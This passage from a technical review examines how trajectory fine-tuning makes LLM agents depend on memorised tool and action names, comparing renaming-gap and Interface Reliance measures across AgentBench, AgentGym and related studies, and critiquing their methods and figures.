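| Gemma 3 4B | 5.51 / 2.08 | 13.22 / 14.27 | 4.02 / 0.09 |
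| Gemma 3 12B | 1.76 / 1.23 | 8.27 / 11.37 | 1.45 / 0.01 |

Before training, the same four models averaged at most 0.02 old-name calls per task in ALFWorld and 0.15 in SciWorld, so training clearly created the habit in these two environments.

Gemma 3 4B also kept using old names after error messages corrected it. It averaged 13.2 old-name calls per SciWorld task under synonyms. Only the first such call in a run can come before an error message, so on average at least 12 per task came after one. Some of these may involve a different action from the one corrected, since each message names a single replacement and SciWorld has 26 actions.

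Old-name calls do not explain all the lost points. In ALFWorld, Gemma 3 12B made fewer of them with symbols than with synonyms, but its renaming gap was larger with symbols, at 33 points compared with 14.5. In Movie, where the agent queries a film database, Gemma 3 4B made no old-name calls with symbols but still fell from 60 to 25 per cent, although on only 20 tasks. An agent may choose the wrong symbol, or a changed label may disrupt the format of its whole reply.

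Gu and colleagues give an example of a format failure from AgentBench's database environment. The agent was asked for the number of medals won by the United States. It skipped the query and replied with the column heading "Total", then made up two more questions from the user and answered those too.

The count also has an exception in SQLGym, where the model often used the old name even before any trajectory training. In SQLGym the agent writes database queries, and the "action name" is the label `sql` that conventionally opens a block of query code. When synonyms replaced the action names, Gemma 3 4B used the old label 6.91 times per task before training and 0.41 times after it. The label is very common in ordinary text and code, so this habit probably came from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of general text.

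### How well the comparison isolates training

GPT-5-mini's score, which collapsed with symbols on AgentBench's WebShop, also fell on AgentGym's version, from 21.9 to 6.7 with synonyms and to 7.3 with symbols. The model never called an action by its old name there, so the renaming must have hurt it in some other way.

For AgentLM, the synonym result is better evidence than the symbol result. With symbols, GPT-5-mini scored about as low as the AgentLM models on the same AgentBench tasks. With synonyms, the three GPT models scored between 34.2 and 56.4, while the three AgentLM models scored between 1.3 and 4.4. Gu and colleagues do not report renamed scores for the Llama 2 models that AgentLM was fine-tuned from, so on AgentBench they compare fine-tuned Llama 2 with commercial models of a different kind. Their AgentGym comparison is stronger because it tests the same model before and after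 training.

Even then, the conclusion can depend on the measure. In AgentGym's WebShop, training widened Gemma 3 4B's synonym gap from 16.8 to 35.2 points, which suggests that the model became more brittle. But the share of its score with the original names that it kept under synonyms rose from 41 to 59 per cent, which suggests the opposite. The model also made 4.02 old-name calls per task after training, up from 0.43, which supports the view that it had formed some new dependence on those names. The result for Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld is clearer, because its success fell in absolute terms under both renamings.

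Several environments have too few tasks to show much about the effect of renaming. Weather and Movie have 20 tasks each, and Maze and Wordle have 25 each, so one task changes the success rate by 4 or 5 percentage points. Training also lowered Qwen3-14B's success on the original interface in both Maze and Wordle from 100 to 32 per cent, which left little room for renaming to lower it further.

The wrapper for AgentBench's ALFWorld leaves the game's commands unchanged. It renames only the labels THOUGHT and ACTION, which mark the two parts of the agent's reply, to THINK and MOVE or to z1 and z2. The 13-billion-parameter AgentLM scored 40 per cent with the original labels, 30 with the new words and 0 with the symbols. This is evidence that the agent relies on the reply format, which is also part of the interface, but it does not show whether the agent had memorised "go to". Gu and colleagues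 list 50 test tasks for this environment, but all its scores are multiples of 5, which suggests there were 20, so the fall from 40 to 0 would be eight tasks.

Gu and colleagues toned down their summary between versions. In the abstract of their February 2026 preprint, they wrote that trajectory fine-tuning "substantially amplifies interface shortcutting" and that models without it "remain largely stable".

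Gu and colleagues were more cautious in the abstract they published with the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. They wrote that such training "can amplify" the reliance, that agents degrade sharply "in several environments", and that other agents are "often more stable". The results fit this later wording better, because GPT-5-mini's scores fell and some trained agents kept most of their WebShop score.

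### Do few actions and many runs favour meaning?

Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what actions do when each action has plenty of training data. Dividing the number of training runs by the number of actions gives a rough test of this. For Qwen3-8B after training, the last column shows the average of its two renamed scores as a share of its original score.

| AgentGym environment | Actions | Runs per action | Rounds per run | Score kept |
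|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 2 | 1,965 | 5.1 | 96% |
| ALFWorld | 13 | 186 | 13.3 | 73% |
| TextCraft | 3 | 125 | 8.0 | 94% |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid) | 8 | 101 | 5.7 | 102% |
| SciWorld | 26 | 82 | 19.9 | 73% |
| Weather | 19 | 16 | 5.5 | 106% |

WebShop and SciWorld fit the explanation, but Weather, where the agent looks up weather data, does not. Qwen3-8B's score did not fall there, and it made no calls with the old action names, although Weather should be the worst case because it has 19 actions and only 16 runs for each. The score is imprecise because there are only 20 test tasks, but the other three trained models also made almost no calls with the old names.

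The losses in this table track run length more closely. The two environments with long runs are the two with large losses, as one would expect if each further action is another chance to use a wrong name. Gu and colleagues similarly point out that mistakes have little room to build up in SQLGym and Mind2Web, where the agent acts only about once. Six environments and one model are too few to establish whether run length is the cause.

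The AgentBench results fit the explanation poorly. The 13-billion-parameter AgentLM kept 6 per cent of its score in WebShop, which has two actions, and 83 per cent in the knowledge graph task. ALFWorld is a weaker counterexample than WebShop. It also shows strong reliance and is counted as having two functions, but those functions are the two reply labels.

The database environment has two actions and 538 runs, and Gu and colleagues cite it as a case where such conditions led to robust agents. On its 300 tasks, the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM scored 38 per cent with every set of names, but the 70-billion-parameter AgentLM fell from 42 per cent to 2 per cent with synonyms and 13.3 per cent with symbols. Both models were trained on the same actions and runs, so the number of each cannot explain the difference. Gu and colleagues' advice to split complex trajectories into simpler ones that each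 focus on one tool may still be sound, but they did not test it.

### Is a renamed tool harder for any model?

Small models can do poorly with unfamiliar tool names even without trajectory fine-tuning. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on RoTBench, a set of 105 requests in which the model must choose the right tool. They changed the tool names but kept the descriptions the same.

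| Correct tool chosen | Original names | Slightly misspelled | Meaningless | Shuffled among tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 37.1% | 31.9% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.5% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.4% | 13.3% | 11.4% | 21.9% |

Changing a few letters in the tool names lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21 points. Names taken from other tools were misleading but did less harm than meaningless names. Lee and colleagues conclude that small models depend on plausible-looking names and often write a familiar name that is not on the list.

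The proposed remedy, PA-Tool, renames tools to suit the model. The model generates 32 candidate names from a tool's description, and PA-Tool picks the one with the most close variants among the others, on the theory that candidates cluster around names that were common in the model's pretraining data. With these names, Llama 3.1 8B picked the right tool 68.6 per cent of the time, up from 58.1. Fine-tuning the model instead, on about 2,500 tool-selection examples from another benchmark, raised the figure only to 61.0. Adding the preferred names to the fine-tuned model brought it to 65.7.

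A renaming gap can thus combine habits from pretraining and from the recorded trajectories. Qwen3-8B's scores before training separate the two cleanly in ALFWorld, where renaming the actions did not lower them. In SciWorld, the model already had gaps of 4.8 and 9.3 points, which training widened to 19.1 and 26.7.

Renaming seems to affect more recent models less. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 dialogues that each called for one tool. Renaming the tool's parameters, the labelled inputs that a call must fill in, lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Adding outdated examples or marketing language to the descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points, and adding a second tool with an overlapping description lowered it by 4.7. Accuracy on unchanged tools varied by a point between runs, so the effect of renaming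 could be zero.

This experiment was an easier test than PIPE because the tools kept their names and the model had only one tool available until the researchers added a second. When a checking program listed the errors in a call and allowed one more attempt, Qwen3.5-9B repaired 19 of the 22 calls that the combined changes had broken. By contrast, Gu and colleagues' trained agents often repeated an old name even after a message gave them the new one. However, the repair step offered more help than PIPE's error message, since it sometimes forced the model to use a particular tool.

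Renaming tools appears to lower the accuracy of the strongest general models only slightly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They changed the tools' naming conventions and data formats, then divided each model's accuracy after the change by its accuracy before, capping the ratio at 1. Most models scored close to 1. Rewording the users' instructions hurt many of them more. They caution that their changes cover only some of those an agent would meet in use. They also changed names and formats together, so they did not measure the effect of renaming alone.

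## Tests that offer the old and new names together

PIPE's wrapper rejects the old action names, so it tests whether an agent can manage without them. In a second test, Gu and colleagues let the agent use either the original name or a synonym for every action, and counted how often it used each.

In the knowledge graph task, for example, the prompt lists the action `get_relations` and gives `list_relations` as its alias. The agent can write either one at any step and get the same result. A second version puts `list_relations` first and gives `get_relations` as the alias. The agent attempts every task under both versions.

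### From counts to one number

For task $k$, let $a_k$ be the number of times the agent used an original name and $b_k$ the number of times it used a synonym. Each task has a ratio $r_k$, and Interface Reliance (IR) combines the ratios of all $K$ tasks:

$$r_k = \frac{a_k+\alpha}{b_k+\alpha}, \qquad \text{IR} = \left(r_1 \cdot r_2 \cdots r_K\right)^{1/K}$$

An IR of 1 means that the agent has no preference on average. A higher value means that it favours the original names, and a lower one means that it favours the synonyms. The smoothing constant $\alpha$, which is 1 in the main results, prevents division by zero when the agent never uses one of the names.

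This is the geometric mean of the ratios, which one can also compute by averaging their logarithms and taking the exponential. Gu and colleagues justify this choice with GPT-3.5's behaviour in BabyAI. In many tasks it used a synonym once and an original name never, and in many others it used original names 20 times and a synonym never. With $\alpha = 1$, the two kinds of task have ratios of

$$\frac{0+1}{1+1} = 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{20+1}{0+1} = 21$$

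The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 21 is 10.75, which comes almost entirely from the second task. The geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 21} \approx 3.2$.

The arithmetic mean has a worse problem, which is that inverting the ratios can reverse its conclusion. The inverted ratios are 2 and 1/21, and their arithmetic mean is about 1.02, which would indicate a slight preference for the synonyms on the same two tasks. Their geometric mean is 0.31, or 1 divided by 3.2, so it leads to the same conclusion as before.

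Even 3.2 may overstate GPT-3.5's preference in these two tasks. Gu and colleagues observe that an agent tends to stick with whichever name it uses first. If so, the 20 calls reflect a single decision, and the agent chose each kind of name once. IR gives the longer run more weight, even if it is longer only because the agent got stuck repeating an action.

Task length also limits how high IR can go. With $\alpha = 1$, an agent that always uses the original names scores 6 on a task with five actions and 21 on a task with twenty. The same IR can therefore mean a nearly exclusive preference in a short environment and a much weaker one in SciWorld, where runs are long. An agent that used the original name twice and the synonym never would score 3, which Gu and colleagues read as using the original name about three times as often.

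Changing $\alpha$ affects the size of the result more than its direction. For the trained Gemma 3 4B in SciWorld, IR is 11.58 with $\alpha = 0.5$, 7.69 with $\alpha = 1$ and 5.09 with $\alpha = 2$.

### Why the order has to be reversed

Models choosing between equivalent tools often take the first one listed. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five recent models pairs of order-placing tools that differed only in tool name or server name. All five models picked the first tool in 92 to 100 per cent of trials, and they chose the more common name about half the time. If a test always listed the original names first, such models would appear to prefer those names strongly when they were really choosing by position.

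The direction of the effect of listing order varies between models. When *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested two identical listings, the first tool's share was 72 points higher for two of the models, but Claude chose the second more often.

Reversing the order removes this effect from the average but also hides it. An agent that always used the first name on the list would strongly favour the original names in one run and the synonyms in the other. If the runs were equally long, its IR would be 1, the same as for an agent that mixed the names evenly.

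Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, avoid this by reporting the effects of tool and position separately. They gave seven models groups of five interchangeable tools and, for each request, rotated the list so that each tool came first once. They calculated what share of the choices would have to change to make the selection even across tools, and did the same for positions. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the shares were 25 per cent for tools and 50 per cent for positions. For the largest Qwen3 model, they were 33 and 17 per cent. Publishing IR for each order would similarly show whether a value near 1 came from indifference or from choosing by list position.

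### Results against each model's starting point

In AgentGym, Gu and colleagues measured IR for the same four models before and after trajectory fine-tuning.

| IR, before → after | SciWorld | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 → 2.65 | 1.00 → 1.42 | 0.94 → 1.22 | 1.02 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 → 3.94 | 1.02 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.11 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 → 7.69 | 0.99 → 4.37 | 1.05 → 1.55 | 0.96 → 1.22 |
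| Gemma 3 12B | 0.22 → 4.20 | 0.99 → 1.75 | 1.08 → 1.80 | 0.96 → 1.15 |

The starting point matters most in SciWorld, where all four models favoured the synonyms before training. Qwen3-8B's IR rose fivefold, though only to 2.65. Gemma 3 12B's IR rose 19-fold and Gemma 3 4B's rose about ninefold, although the 12B model ended with the lower IR.

Blankenstein and colleagues report a similar case. They trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with one tool's documentation, after which the model chose that tool 12.8 per cent of the time, up from 0.6 per cent. An even split among the five tools would have given it 20 per cent. Anyone who saw only the final figure would conclude that the model avoided the tool, although training had made the model about 20 times as likely to choose it.

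The IR results in SciWorld and ALFWorld agree with the earlier counts of how often agents used old names after the wrapper had banned them. In both environments, the four trained models rank in the same order on IR as on old-name calls under synonyms, with Gemma 3 4B highest, then Gemma 3 12B, which suggests that both tests detect the same habit. In Wordle, every model's IR was between 0.94 and 1.03, and none called the old name in the renaming test.

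The 13-billion-parameter AgentLM has the highest IR on AgentBench, 15.50 in ALFWorld. An agent would get this score if it used the original names 14 or 15 times per task and never used the synonyms, and the values for the other two settings of $\alpha$ imply almost the same count. However, only the reply labels have a second name in this environment, so the result is about the reply format.

As in the renaming test, AgentLM lacks a proper baseline. Gu and colleagues compare it with GPT-3.5 and Qwen3-14B, which can also strongly prefer one name. In the Linux terminal, GPT-3.5 scored 2.72, the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM 1.38, and the 70-billion-parameter AgentLM 3.90. The original name there is "bash" and the synonym is "exec", so GPT-3.5 may simply have picked the word that is more common in writing about Linux.

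### Inconsistencies in the published method and figures

Gu and colleagues describe two ways of combining the results from the two listing orders. In the main text of the February preprint, they average each task's counts across the two runs and then compute IR. In the appendix, they compute the average logarithm for each run, average the two results and take the exponential.

These methods can give different answers. Suppose an agent always uses the first name listed, and on one task it makes ten calls when the original names come first and two when the synonyms do. The average counts are 5 and 1, which give $(5+1)/(1+1) = 3$. The ratios for the separate runs are 11 and 1/3, and their geometric mean is about 1.9. Both results suggest a preference for the original names, although the agent chose only by position. Reversing the order therefore cancels the effect of position only when both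 runs have the same number of calls.

The appendix table of arithmetic means, which Gu and colleagues include to show that this kind of average is unstable, has a more serious problem. The arithmetic mean of positive numbers can never be lower than their geometric mean, but with $\alpha = 1$, five of the table's 54 entries are lower than the corresponding geometric means, all of them for trained models.

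| Trained model and environment | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean (IR) | 1 / IR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, SciWorld | 0.25 | 7.69 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 12B, SciWorld | 1.04 | 4.20 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-14B, SciWorld | 1.23 | 3.94 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 4B, ALFWorld | 1.18 | 4.37 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B, BabyAI | 1.13 | 1.80 | 0.56 |

The software most likely computed the arithmetic means with the ratio inverted, dividing synonym uses by original uses. The geometric mean of the inverted ratios would be 1/IR, and every arithmetic mean in the table is at least that large, as it must be. Confusing the two methods of averaging over listing orders could cause a small mismatch, but is unlikely to explain the thirtyfold one for Gemma 3 4B in SciWorld. The two sets of names are also mixed up in the appendix, where the sample prompt labelled as listing the synonyms first starts with the original names.

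An inverted ratio would undermine one of the arguments for IR. Gu and colleagues point out that the arithmetic means do not follow the trends in IR. In SciWorld, the means fall after training while IR rises, but they should fall if the ratio is inverted. The BabyAI example is still a good reason to prefer the geometric mean. Gu and colleagues' ICML abstract describes IR as before and contains no IR figures, so it does not show whether the ratio is inverted. It links to public code that others could use to recompute the table.

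The choice of environments is also odd. Gu and colleagues write that they selected six AgentGym environments for this test because agents often called invalid action names there, but their counts show no such calls in Maze or Wordle. They left out AgentGym's WebShop, where Gemma 3 4B made about four invalid calls per task, so none of the newer models with trajectory fine-tuning has an IR for WebShop.

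### When IR and the renaming gap disagree

The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same agent. The scores below are success rates, except in WebShop, where they are average rewards.

| Agent and environment | IR | Original score | Synonym score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM 13B, ALFWorld | 15.50 | 40 | 30 |
| AgentLM 13B, database | 1.23 | 38 | 38 |
| AgentLM 13B, WebShop | 1.00 | 61.2 | 4.4 |
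| AgentLM 70B, database | 2.20 | 42 | 2 |
| AgentLM 70B, WebShop | 0.93 | 50.2 | 2.3 |

The 13-billion-parameter AgentLM showed no preference for the old names in WebShop but lost nearly 57 points when it could no longer use them. In ALFWorld it used the old names almost exclusively but lost only 10 points when it had to use synonyms.

A separate experiment confirms AgentLM's sharp drop in WebShop. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) renamed "search" and "click" to "find" and "press", and the 7-billion-parameter AgentLM's reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5. Qwen3-8B kept most of its WebShop score with the same synonyms, so the choice of synonyms probably does not explain why AgentLM did so much worse.

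One reason for the disagreement is that the IR test keeps the old name in the prompt. A line that gives "select" as an alias of "click" defines the new name with a word the agent already knows. In the renaming test, the agent sees only "select" and has to work out its role from the rest of the prompt. An agent could therefore use both names freely in the IR test and still fail the renaming test.

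An agent can also have an IR of 1.00 without being indifferent to the names. It may have followed the order of the list, or used only the old names in half the tasks and only the synonyms in the other half. It may also have made no valid calls, since two counts of zero give $(0+1)/(0+1) = 1$. The 13-billion-parameter AgentLM's IR in WebShop is 1.00 for all three values of $\alpha$, which is consistent with each of these explanations. Raw counts and success rates would help to tell them apart, but the IR tables contain neither.

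IR measures an agent's preference between two names that both work, while the renaming gap measures how well the agent adapts when one of them stops working. Li and colleagues found a similar difference in five models choosing between two email tools, only one of which could send a copy to a second recipient. When the request did not mention a copy, the models picked the first tool on the list in 81 to 100 per cent of trials. When the request mentioned a copy, all five always picked the tool that could send it, even if that tool was listed second. Despite their preference for the first tool, the models used the list of inputs that each tool accepts when the choice mattered.

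Whether a model adapts may also depend on how the test presents the new names. Tajdini and colleagues replaced "search" and "click" with neutral identifiers and measured a reward of 75.7 for the 7-billion-parameter AgentLM before any further training. Gu and colleagues used the symbols z1 and z2 and measured 2.4 for the same model. Both groups used a layer that translated the names, and neither experiment shows why the rewards differ.

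Which measure is more useful depends on whether the old names still work. Software providers sometimes keep an old name working for a while after introducing a new one, and during that time an agent with a high IR loses nothing. Once the provider removes the old name, the renaming gap better predicts how much performance the agent will lose. IR is still useful for detecting a habit that training has created, because the agent can fall back on a familiar name if a synonym is confusing. A low IR does not show that the agent could work without the familiar name.

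## Tests repeated at every checkpoint

The tests described so far measure an agent once, after training ends. A 15-point renaming gap at that stage could be growing, shrinking or steady, and a developer choosing among saved checkpoints needs to know which. Gu and colleagues therefore repeated both tests during training.

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on AgentInstruct for eight epochs and tested it after each one in two AgentBench environments, the database and the Linux terminal. In the database, the renaming changes the two labels that mark whether the agent is running a query or giving its answer. "Operation" becomes "Execute" or z1, and "Answer" becomes "Reply" or z2. In the terminal, "bash", "finish" and "answer" become "exec", "done" and "reply", or z1 to z3. They ran each checkpoint through the tasks five times, once for each of the three sets of names and twice for IR, which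 needs both listing orders. They published the results only as curves, without a table of values, so the directions of the effects are more certain than their sizes.

### Three patterns

In the database environment, early training raised success with the original names and lowered it with the new ones. IR rose over the same epochs, so the agent was also choosing the original names more often when both worked. With further training, success with the new names recovered, the gap between the two success rates narrowed, and IR fell slightly. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a partial shift back towards learning what the actions do.

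A developer who tested only on the original interface in the early epochs would have thought training was going well. If they had stopped then, they would have kept a checkpoint that was more brittle than the ones before and after it.

The Linux terminal showed a weaker recovery, mainly when symbols replaced the names.

For SciWorld, Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B on trajectories from that environment alone, again for eight epochs. Qwen3-8B's success stayed relatively high with the original names, well below that with synonyms, and lower still with symbols. Gemma 3 4B did not close its gap either. IR stayed high and varied little for both models, and it was higher for Gemma 3 4B at every value of the smoothing constant. The main experiments, which used one epoch on trajectories from all of AgentGym, give an idea of the size of these gaps. There, Qwen3-8B's SciWorld gaps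 were 19 points with synonyms and 27 with symbols, and Gemma 3 4B's were 29 and 31.

| Environment | Pattern | Success with new names | What the original curve alone would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Temporary, at least in part | Falls, then recovers | Early progress is sound, so an early stop is safe |
| Linux terminal | Partly recovering | Recovers weakly, mainly with symbols | Nothing about which new names the agent can handle |
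| SciWorld | Lasting | Stays well below the original | The agent has learned the task, so any late checkpoint will do |

If gaps widen and then narrow, two agents trained on the same data may differ only because training stopped at different points. This could explain why the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM kept its full database score under renaming while the 70-billion version lost most of its own. This is only a guess, because nobody has tested earlier checkpoints of either model.

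### The puzzle in the Linux terminal

Gu and colleagues suggest that the recovery is weaker because the old habit is harder to overcome when the new names carry no meaning. If so, success should recover first with synonyms, but the recovery appeared mainly with symbols, which are the names without meaning. They may have swapped the two kinds of renaming when describing the result. Otherwise, their explanation does not fit it.

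The choice of synonyms may explain this result. Two of the three already have meanings in the shell, where `exec` replaces the running shell with another program and `done` closes a loop. An agent that must write "exec" as a label before shell commands could easily confuse the two uses. The symbols have no such second meaning. Repeating the test with "run" and "complete" would show whether these particular words hurt the agent's performance.

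A synonym might also trigger the old habit more strongly than a symbol because it resembles the old name. The earlier counts of old-name calls support this idea in ALFWorld, where all four trained models used the old names more often with synonyms than with symbols, but not in SciWorld, where they did the reverse.

### How much the curves can show

If all eight checkpoints had the same true success rate of 40 per cent, the standard error of each score would be about 2.8 points on the 300 database test tasks and 4.1 points on the 144 terminal tasks. The expected difference between the highest and lowest of the eight scores would be about 2.85 standard errors, or 8 points in the database and 12 in the terminal. The real differences would be somewhat smaller because every checkpoint is tested on the same tasks, but a modest dip and recovery could still be due to chance.

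The database result is more convincing than that because success with the new names and IR moved together. However, both measures come from the same eight checkpoints, and Gu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so one unusual training run could have produced both changes.

Gu and colleagues also describe the training inconsistently. Their appendix applies the settings of the main runs (one epoch, with only the final checkpoint saved) to all trajectory fine-tuning unless they specify otherwise. The case study specifies eight epochs, but it also needs a saved copy after each one. They may have changed the settings for this experiment or trained separate models for one epoch, two epochs and so on.

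The difference matters because of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The appendix describes a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate towards zero by the end of a run. At epoch 3, the updates are therefore still large in a long run but close to zero in a run that ends there, so the copies saved from the two runs could behave quite differently under renaming.

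Differences in training data also complicate the comparison between environments. The model tested in the database and the terminal was trained on AgentInstruct's six environments, each with its own list of actions, while the SciWorld models were trained only on SciWorld, where the list never changes. Earlier experiments on small models suggest that varied training data favours reading from the context over memorising. The gap in SciWorld may therefore have lasted because the training set was narrow, not because of SciWorld itself. Training on the database trajectories alone for eight epochs would help separate these explanations. If the recovery disappeared, the mixture of environments would be the likely cause of the recovery.

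Too little training does not easily explain the lasting gap. One epoch of SciWorld contains roughly 42,000 actions, while eight epochs of the database runs contain about 18,000. SciWorld has more distinct actions to learn, but one epoch still provides more examples per distinct action than eight epochs of the database runs.

| Training data | Runs | Rounds per run | Actions in the list | Uses per action over eight epochs |
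|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,120 | 19.9 | 26 | 13,000 |
| Database | 538 | 4.1 | 2 | 8,900 |
| Linux terminal | 195 | 7.7 | 3 | 4,000 |

These are averages, and some of SciWorld's actions, such as "flush", are probably much rarer than others. Counting old-name calls for each action would show whether the habit is strongest for common or rare actions.

Gu and colleagues conclude that IR and renaming tests make it possible to select checkpoints more reliably. Their experiment shows that these measures reveal changes that the original score does not. But they did not select a checkpoint this way and then test it with a further set of names, so the experiment does not show that such a checkpoint is better in use. They also tested only three environments and two models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

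### A second agent study, with numbers

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested a different agent at four points in its training. They built a simulated service with 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, such as one that finds a place's coordinates from its name. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples for 800 steps, saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, and tested each checkpoint on 880 tasks that take one to six tool calls.

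In most tests, they changed one tool at a time and repeated the test for three tools. For example, `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` in the synonym test and `Tool_r6t7` in the random-identifier test. In a third test, which they call a semantic trap, they kept the old name in the list but changed its description to forbid the old use, and added a new tool with the synonym name to perform the original function. They also moved the whole service to medical registration, which changed the requests and all 12 tool names but kept the same logic. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three tools where a test was repeated.

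| Test | Before training | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 29.3 | 65.6 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| Synonym | 27.2 | 64.2 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 78.5 |
| Random identifier | 22.4 | 48.6 | 58.2 | 62.6 | 65.2 |
| Semantic trap | 20.8 | 34.7 | 47.1 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Medical service | 26.8 | 39.4 | 54.6 | 54.7 | 59.2 |

The original curve rose by only 1.5 points in the 400 steps after step 400, so a developer who watched only that curve could reasonably stop there. Over the same steps, success with random identifiers rose by 7 points, and its gap with the original curve narrowed from 22.6 points to 17.1. The synonym gap narrowed from 6 points to under 4.

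Unlike in the database pattern, average success with the new names never fell, but one test matches that pattern closely. When Lv and colleagues inserted "1" into a tool's name (`get_1_adult_cost_by_name`), success fell from 64.0 per cent at step 200 to 58.6 at step 400, while success with the original name rose by 15 points. Success with the altered name then recovered to 64.4 and 66.9. Adding "the" or "for" to the names of the other two tools caused almost no loss at any checkpoint, so the pattern can depend on a single tool.

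In the semantic trap, the same model's gap persisted over the same steps, with accuracy 31 to 34 points below the original at all four checkpoints. The paper's measure of calls to the forbidden tool averaged 3.7 before training, 24.2 at step 200 and 17.7 at step 800. Whether a gap narrows can therefore depend on the kind of change as well as on the environment. In this test the familiar name remains on the list, so the model can still pick it out of habit, much as in the IR test.

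The later checkpoints did better than the earlier ones on every test in the table, but Lv and colleagues write that the fine-tuned agent relies on memorised names and becomes less robust as training continues. The random-identifier gap was only 6.9 points before training, so training did widen it overall.

Part of the disagreement comes from how errors are reported. With a random identifier for the distance tool, the share of invalid tool calls fell from 13.8 per cent at step 200 to 9.5 per cent at step 800. With the original name, it fell by a much larger proportion, from about 3.4 to 0.13 per cent. The ratio of the first error rate to the second therefore rose from 4 to 74, although the agent made fewer mistakes with both names.

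The checkpoint at step 200 solved 65.6 per cent of the original tasks, but 76.6 per cent when the label for a tool's inputs changed from "args" to "arguments", and 84.7 per cent when the requests contained irrelevant chatter. Something specific to the original test evidently lowered the model's score, so the gap measured against that test at step 200 is probably too small. The gap's peak at step 400 may therefore be an artefact, but its later narrowing is not affected. The averages also understate the harm to tasks that need the renamed tool, because they include tasks that never use it and so can't fail because of its new name.

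Lv and colleagues also trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks itself and receives a reward for correct answers. The random-identifier gap was 1.2 points at step 40, 8.8 at step 80 and 5.3 at step 280. The gap was smaller than after fine-tuning, but it also grew and then shrank, so this pattern does not require imitating a teacher's exact words.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tests outside agent training

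Studies of reasoning have measured more checkpoints than either agent study. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) compares familiar tests with out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, which deliberately differ from the training data. The main task is a card game in which the model must combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test.

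An 11-billion-parameter Llama model's OOD accuracy peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then declined. Its accuracy on the familiar rule kept rising, and its loss on familiar test data kept falling. Jin and colleagues call this OOD forgetting and distinguish it from ordinary overfitting, in which the loss on familiar test data would rise. They point out that a developer watching only scores on familiar data would miss the best OOD checkpoint.

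The order was reversed in Gu and colleagues' database environment, where success with the new names fell first and rose later. Part of the early rise in the card game came from the model learning the required reply format, which it had done by checkpoint 50. Such a rise is less likely in an agent that can already use an environment before training, as Qwen3-8B could in ALFWorld and SciWorld.

A separate run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model shows how uneven an OOD curve can be.

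| Checkpoint | 100 | 500 | 900 | 1,300 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar rule, % solved | 20.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 67.5 |
| New rule, % solved | 19.7 | 15.4 | 12.0 | 17.9 | 13.2 | 12.8 |

Of 234 test hands, the model solved 28 under the new rule at checkpoint 900, 42 at checkpoint 1,300 and 31 at checkpoint 1,400. Someone who stopped testing at checkpoint 1,300 would have reported a recovery that had mostly disappeared by checkpoint 1,400. An agent's success curve with eight points could mislead in the same way.

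The peak sometimes came late. Jin and colleagues ran two further tasks. In a navigation task, the model learned to turn by compass direction and then had to turn left or right, which is close to a change of interface. In a matrix task, it learned to find the rank and then had to find the determinant. Across the four pairings of these tasks with the two models, OOD accuracy peaked at checkpoints 45, 95, 50 and 650, and the researchers switched to reinforcement learning at 60, 100, 140 and 800 respectively. Three of those peaks fell in the last third of the training before the switch. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), a related preprint, reports a peak about 20 per cent of the way through training. It appears to come from the same group, so it adds little independent support. Its researchers also found the peak by searching for the best OOD score among many checkpoints, which tends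 to select one that scored well partly by chance.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on general reasoning data and found that it did best on broader out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks at checkpoint 0, before fine-tuning. Its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions in its prompt, fell at every measured point.

| Checkpoint | 0 | 200 | 600 | 1,400 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
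|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval score | 54.2 | 51.8 | 47.3 | 44.5 | 42.9 | 39.4 |

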